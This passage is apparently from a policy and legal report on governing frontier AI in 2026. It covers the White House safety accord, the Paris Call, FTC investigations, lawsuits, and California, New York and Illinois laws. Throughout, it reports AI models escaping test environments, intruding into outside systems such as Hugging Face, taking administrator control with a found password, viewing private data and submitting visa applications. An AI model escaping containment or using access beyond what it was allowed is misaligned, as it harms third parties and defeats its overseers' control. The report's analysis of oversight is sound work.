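The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the July 2023 voluntary commitments described in Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023).

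Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies understood they had to police themselves. It contains no penalties.

### Why the companies signed

The companies faced no immediate threat of a federal law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

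The companies also gave up little by signing the accord, which may explain why a weak threat was enough. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. If *C* is close to zero, signing is worthwhile even if it only slightly lowers the chance of legislation. The companies also got a friendly public appearance with the president, who defended their data centres at the event.

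The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become "laws and regulations" over time, so both supporters and opponents of regulation can use it. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, but Basu reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as if the work were finished. If lawmakers agree with Sacks, the accord will have made a stronger law less likely.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, answered that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Narayanan's argument is strongest for the technical controls, because nobody yet knows how to specify them well. It justifies leaving out penalties less well,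 because a law could punish a company for having no auditor without telling it how to build a model.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, a senior defence official; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

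The task force's first action was about a specific incident. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. In mid-October the task force's leaders warned all the companies that late notification, poor corrective action and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but didn't say how they would respond to such failures. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks and other problems.

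The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

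According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. But a body that he merely permitted would lack FINRA's statutory authority over its members.

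The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. The White House then published these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assign its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
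| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let outside evaluators in, and those arrangements may count toward the auditor commitment because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". The accord sets no date for an auditor to finish its work, and the companies will choose their own auditors, which calls the auditors' independence into question.

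### How far the accord binds

The December deadlines made parts of the accord more precise, but they did not add a penalty:

| Condition | Accord as signed in September | After the December deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| The duty is precise | No, since "robust" controls can mean almost anything | Partly, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or doesn't |
| Outsiders can see a breach | Hardly, since the checkers report to the company's own board | Partly, since the public can see whether a company announces its plan |
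| Someone is entitled to act | No | No |
| The consequence exceeds the gain | No penalty | No penalty |
| There is no easy exit | Any company can walk away | Any company can walk away |

The government still has some leverage. A company that ignored the deadlines would embarrass a president who controls large contracts and whose task force includes the head of the FTC. But how that leverage is used depends on the president. The White House could overlook a missed deadline to avoid admitting that its accord had failed, or punish a company it dislikes for a small lapse.

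The first layer describes almost exactly what went wrong at OpenAI in July, when models got into outside systems. But staff had raised concerns before the intrusion, so the fourth layer might have helped more. If independent directors had learned in June that models were reaching the internet without permission, they could have asked why the tests should resume. The internal team would have had to recognise the danger and bypass the leaders in charge to report it.

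### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House accord, France sought a similar agreement from a wider group. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

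The words "where appropriate" leave each company to decide when an outsider should test its models, so the Paris Call is even harder to violate than the accord. Its incident alerts could be more useful, because a model that escapes in one country can attack a server in another.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris pledge. Google and Meta had signed the earlier one in Washington, Microsoft signed only in Paris, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Companies can therefore choose the pledge that suits them, or the government they most want to please.

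### Pressure against safety rules

Companies also put pressure on politicians. In California, they defeated SB 1047, a bill that would have met most of the five conditions, with help from prominent members of Congress. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. If a breach caused serious harm, the state could have sued the developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later breaches.

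Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it.

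Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection was serious, and developers have since found cheaper ways to build capable models, but it was a reason to extend the law rather than leave the largest models without one. The veto shows that one official can defeat a majority of legislators, and California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto for more than forty years. We can't tell from the veto how much the lobbying mattered, because Newsom may have had the same doubts without it.

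Campaign money can stop a bill much earlier. In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million and backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Its first named opponent was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Spending like this can influence other legislators whether or not the candidate wins, because they can see that sponsoring a similar bill might lead to spending against them.

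On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is at most a fifth of what Leading the Future started with.

A company whose leaders help fund a president's political campaigns has less reason to fear his threats. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI. Nothing in the public record shows that the donation affected the accord's terms.

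Elections can reverse policy even without lobbying. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used an existing statute to order the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three weeks later, the United States declined to sign the joint statement of an AI summit in Paris. Computer Weekly reported that Vice President JD Vance stressed deregulation at the summit.

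The administration has since pressed other governments to follow. In September 2026, it secured agreement from G20 members to the "Carolina Principles", which call on governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to weigh the cost of delaying new products, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Trump also dismissed the idea of doing much with China on AI safety, saying the United States was ahead.

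### What employees knew by November

Employees can judge the risks better than voters or most officials, and some were alarmed by late 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

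OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause on the general release of new advanced models.

The timing suggests that staff had some influence, but Anthropic's leaders had been calling for a slower pace since September and may already have decided. Conversations with insiders also can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Employees who have stayed may be less worried than those who have left, or may be waiting for a share sale before they speak out.

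Staff pressure has a further limit if companies keep their best models internal. Customers and outside researchers can't notice problems in a model they have never used, so the public depends even more on employees to report them.

### Which gains last

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted almost seven years. The company removed it from its AI principles in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. The protests of 2018 were long over by then, and nobody outside Google had to approve the change.

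OpenAI will find it harder to undo the concessions it made over its restructuring, because it can't rewrite the terms alone. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised plan go ahead on written conditions, including that OpenAI keep a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. But the conditions did not prevent the July intrusion, which began in an internal test rather than a release.

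Parts of the White House accord may last because, once a company has hired a safety team and an auditor, keeping them costs little and dismissing them would attract attention. A company could much more easily neglect a promise to maintain "robust" controls without anyone noticing. The accord also depends on Trump's interest in it, and his successor might not want to enforce a predecessor's moral bargain.

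The accord could also weaken if it succeeds. If the controls work and a year passes without another serious intrusion, voters and officials will probably turn to other problems. A law will then become less likely, and the companies will have less reason to pay for controls that go beyond their own interests. A new accident would restore the pressure, but only after it had harmed someone.

Lawmakers can avoid this cycle by passing a statute while people are still paying attention. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, introduced the narrower SB 53, which left out the yearly audits and the duty to be able to shut a model down. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Campaigners got much less than they had asked for in 2024, but a developer can't exempt itself from SB 53 by changing its own policy, and California can still enforce the law when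 AI is no longer in the news.

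## When does breaking a voluntary standard become a legal wrong?

Ordinary law forbids companies to mislead customers, injure people through carelessness or break contracts. These rules don't require a developer to adopt a safety code, but once it has published one, or its rivals follow one, a regulator, an injured person or an insurer may be able to use that code against the developer.

### What counts as deception

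Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three things it must show:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead customers.
2. It would have misled a customer who was acting reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or how they used it.

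The FTC doesn't have to prove that a claim misled anyone. It presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration and honestly held opinions. A developer could therefore call itself the most responsible company in AI with little legal risk, but saying it had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, when it hadn't, would be a false statement of fact.

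Promises about the future are harder to judge, because a company can honestly change its plans. The FTC has a stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or left it on its website after abandoning it. The case also depends on wording. Anthropic says its online Transparency Hub describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which would be harder to prove false than a statement that it had met them all.

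A company can also avoid breaking a safety policy by changing it first. The FTC has limited this tactic for privacy policies. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, with rewriting its privacy policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. A developer that rewrites its framework before training its next model has no similar obligation under the old version, so the tactic mostly still works for safety policies.

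### Why the first breach rarely brings a fine

Section 5 carries no fine for a first offence. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a company can settle by accepting an order without admitting liability, and it becomes liable for a penalty if it later violates that order. The agency can also fine companies that break one of its detailed trade rules, though it has none on AI safety frameworks, or that knowingly do what it has already ruled illegal in a contested case. To win money for consumers after its own proceedings, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found that companies paid nothing in most of the FTC's privacy cases (quoted in a 2017 guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP).

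A second offence can cost a company far more than the first, as it did for Facebook. In 2012 the company accepted an order not to misrepresent how it shared users' information, and paid no fine. According to the FTC (2019), within four months Facebook had removed from its main privacy page a warning that apps used by a person's friends could collect that person's data. It allegedly went on sharing such data until at least June 2018, even for users who had chosen the strictest sharing settings. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. By comparison, European law caps fines for general-purpose AI at 3% of turnover.

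The settlement also imposed a new 20-year order. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and accept an outside assessor whom the FTC could remove. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The White House accord of September 2026 asks AI companies to have a similar board committee and outside assessor, but it doesn't include those penalties.

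Nearly seven years passed between the two Facebook orders, and the company kept growing. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that the settlement gave Zuckerberg and other executives blanket immunity (post reproduced in Digital Trends, 2019).

An order must also be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order didn't define what counted as reasonable. An order requiring an AI company to test its models "responsibly" would probably have the same defect.

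### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The agency can use these records to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

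The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. This lets an outsider see breaches that leave no public trace. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the same day and told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, adds that the company had warned it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny.

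To prove that OpenAI deceived anyone, the FTC would have to find a claim that the Hugging Face intrusion showed to be false, such as one about how securely OpenAI tests its models. The FTC could instead call the testing "unfair", which doesn't require a false claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against the hotel group Wyndham, whose poor security had let hackers in three times. People whose data was on Hugging Face's servers couldn't have protected themselves from OpenAI's models, but the FTC might struggle to show substantial injury because the models obtained only a limited amount of private data.

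### States can ask for more

State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek a fine for a first offence. On the day the FTC issued its demands, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI deceives adults, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into the product and will keep doing so.

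Arkansas's complaint also cites the Hugging Face intrusion. The state wants $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the basic fine would be $1 billion, but if it counted ten misleading statements instead, the fine would be $100,000.

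Arkansas has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Such an order would matter more to OpenAI than most fines, but it may be the hardest part of the case to win. Courts usually fit an order to the wrong the state has proved, and misleading a chatbot's users is a different wrong from running an unsafe internal test. Still, states have obtained large sums from technology companies without a new statute. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

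### False safety claims to investors

Companies can also face legal action for misleading investors. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the securities regulator, the SEC, over its 737 MAX aircraft. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing had assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem in its flight-control software. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that its data might be misused when it had known for more than two years that the data had been misused.

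These cases give a company that sells shares a strong reason to disclose past accidents. In its October filing, Anthropic reported that four models had broken out of their test environments and reached real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed a person's private data. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes these failures as previously undisclosed. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also mentions a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", but an investor would find it much harder to sue over such a general statement.

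### Negligence and the tugboats without radios

A person injured by a developer can sue for negligence even if the developer never promised anything. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Courts often look at what others in the industry do. If most developers take a precaution, a jury can infer that it was known and affordable, which makes it harder for a company that left it out to argue that it took reasonable care.

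Following the industry's custom helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Only one tug company supplied its crews with radios, so the tugs' owner hadn't violated the industry's custom. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what precautions are required.

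In a later case, Hand explained that a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on isolating a test environment to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 1%. The precaution would prevent an expected $9 million of harm, so omitting it would be negligent even if no rival took it.

Hugging Face could have made a strong argument of this kind, since OpenAI had resumed its tests despite earlier warning signs. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic's and Meta's tests had also gone wrong. But if other developers were just as careless, they would be like the tug companies that hadn't bought radios.

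Breaking its own safety framework does not necessarily make a developer negligent. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court overturned a verdict for a customer who had slipped in a Wal-Mart, because the trial judge had let the jury measure reasonable care by the store's own manual. A company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. The jury could still consider the manual as evidence, and a safety framework would be similarly useful. It can show that the developer foresaw a danger and believed a particular safeguard was practical.

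Other developers' safety frameworks would be most useful as evidence where they agree. Stelling and colleagues found them so thin and varied that a court could hardly identify a custom on preventing loss of control, for example. But after The T.J. Hooper, an injured person may only need to show that one developer already takes the precaution at a reasonable cost.

### What courts have made of AI so far

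In one early case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had identified no standard of care that OpenAI had failed to meet, and OpenAI's expert had testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. A widely adopted code would have given Walters a standard against which to judge OpenAI's conduct.

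In the same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead. Garcia had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. The judge allowed her to treat the app as a product, at least for defects in its design, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the point. According to Almazora, Anthropic still tells investors that it is unsettled whether AI is a product or a service.

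The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later added a claim that, before his death, the company had loosened its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to talk of suicide. If they can prove it, the older rules would suggest that OpenAI knew of a safer way to run the product. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026 (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida alleges in a separate suit that OpenAI and Sam Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (quoted in Kampmark, *Defective Products*, 2026).

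### Causation and harms too large to pay for

An injured person must also show that the harm wouldn't have happened if the developer had taken care. That would have been fairly easy for Hugging Face, since OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It would be much harder after an attack with a biological weapon, because the developer could argue that the attacker was to blame and could have got the same help from a textbook or a rival's model.

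A company can still be liable when human error contributes to an accident. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot software and had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages, including a punitive award, was about $243 million.

After human extinction, there would be no one left to sue. Smaller catastrophes could still cause more damage than any company could pay for, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk.

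In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy: courts would add punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, to reflect the larger risk it took. The Hugging Face intrusion might have been a good candidate. However, American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A victim who lost $5 million would therefore normally receive less than $50 million in punitive damages. Weil's proposal would probably need legislation to have its full effect.

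### Contracts and insurance

A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies did this with their data security standard. No federal statute requires a shop to follow it, but the shop's agreement with its bank does, and a shop that refuses can face fees or lose the ability to take cards.

A bank or hospital that buys access to a frontier model could likewise require the developer to follow its own published framework, report incidents within three days and submit to an audit. The contract should name the version of the framework in force at signing, or the developer could change its obligations by revising the framework. Large customers, including governments, have the bargaining power to ask for such terms. Most others have to accept the developer's standard terms, which tend to protect the developer. In its terms for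 schools, for instance, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for third-party features and keeps the right to end a school's access if it believes there is misuse. Contracts also give outsiders little protection. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have enforced a promise that OpenAI had made only to a hospital.

Insurers can make safety a condition of cover, as the nuclear industry's own insurer does with INPO membership. A company that lies about its precautions may lose its insurance entirely. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, a second check on anyone who logs in, but Travelers found that it hadn't done so on all the systems it had named. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

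So far, insurers have been at least as interested in avoiding AI risk as in controlling it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A few months earlier, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. An exclusion can still encourage care, because the developer must then pay for accidents itself. But it removes an outside expert who might have inspected the company before insuring it. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying to provide that inspection by auditing AI agents against its own standard and offering insurance to those that pass.

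### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

Lawsuits over broken promises, like fines, give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's share filing may already show this pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it wants to sound as normal as possible. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but investors' appetite for profit could explain it equally well. Lawsuits can also discourage staff from writing down their worries, since the other side may later read them in court.

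The objection is strongest against deception law, which mostly doesn't apply to a company that says nothing, and weaker against negligence law. A developer that deletes its promise to isolate test environments must still take reasonable care when it runs a dangerous test, and it has lost a document that might have helped it show that it did. The Wal-Mart ruling also protects companies that set themselves higher standards than the law requires. Similarly, American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove a company's negligence by pointing to safety measures it took after the accident, such as any improvements OpenAI made to its monitoring after July.

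Customers and insurers with enough bargaining power can refuse to deal with a company that promises nothing. Otherwise, a legislature has to make companies commit, as California did when SB 53 required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

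## What do the state laws of California, New York and Illinois make binding?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which was previously voluntary. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of SB 53's wording. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be.

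### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 uses two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Running without a break, 10,000 chips that each carried out 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that number in about 116 days. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

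Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's main civil penalty doesn't apply to them if they fail to. A start-up could therefore spend billions of dollars from investors on a dangerous model before it had enough revenue for the penalty to apply.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It can't change them itself, so any update needs a new law.

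### What a developer must publish and report

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, according to the law's text in AGORA. The topics include the capabilities that would make a model a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company will apply, the security of its model weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the dangers of models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

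When a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release, but nobody has to read or approve the report first. A smaller developer's report need only cover basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Developers can include all this in the "system card" that they already publish with most new models.

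California doesn't require a transparency report for models that a company uses only internally, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. It must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office keeps them confidential.

A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names.

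SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, this extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Unlike the FTC's rule on deception, the ban applies even to statements that couldn't mislead customers. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

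An unusual clause in SB 53's penalty section makes it illegal for a large developer to break "its own frontier AI framework". If a company commits in its framework to running a particular test for biological weapons risk before every release, the attorney general can sue it for skipping the test. A rival that never made that commitment can lawfully skip it.

Under this arrangement, legislators didn't have to choose the tests themselves. Choosing them would have been difficult in 2025, and the list might have been useless by 2026.

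But the duty is only as precise and demanding as the company makes it. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks against good practice in other industries, and the median was 18%. SB 53 would hold a company with that score to the framework as written.

SB 53 also lets a large developer rewrite almost anything in its framework, though the developer can't withdraw the framework altogether. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, but no official has to accept the justification. The law was already in force in February 2026, and it didn't prevent Anthropic from giving up its promise to hold back unsafe models whatever its rivals did.

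SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a court might decide that a document admitting inaction isn't a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, therefore probably goes too far when it argues that a company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about these risks. A vague document that mentions all ten topics would be much harder to challenge.

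### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text with one close to SB 53 and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

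Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit. The auditor checks whether the company has a framework and complies with it, so a company can pass with a weak framework.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
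| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | Same wording as California |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Company must register with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
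| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |

The starting point of the reporting deadline matters more than its length. In California, a developer has 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to understand what happened also gets longer to report it. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that there has been an incident, even if its managers avoid drawing that conclusion.

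New York's new office can also write regulations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets it consider further reporting duties if they would help safety and transparency. Large developers fund the office, and none may build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the developer doesn't have to show that its models are safe. The statement only has to give the company's name, addresses, owners and contact details.

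A developer could avoid some of these laws by leaving those states, but few would want to. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have in effect created a national standard, because companies offer the same models everywhere. Congress could still override the state laws.

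### Why the Hugging Face intrusion didn't count

The first serious test of SB 53 came about six months after it took effect. California officials said that the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers only four kinds of event:

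1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and the damage fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion that define a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind of event comes closest, since it doesn't require any harm. But breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion applied.

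New York and Illinois use the same four definitions. If their laws had been in force in July, OpenAI would have had the same argument for not reporting the intrusion to those states.

A broader definition would have made little difference to the public in late July, because OpenAI came forward anyway, but it could have mattered a great deal earlier. If the law had covered escapes that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to report the ones its staff noticed in late May. The report would have been due by the middle of June, about a month before the break-in. The Office of Emergency Services couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, but it could have passed the report to the attorney general or the federal government, and the company's leaders would have had to explain in writing what had happened.

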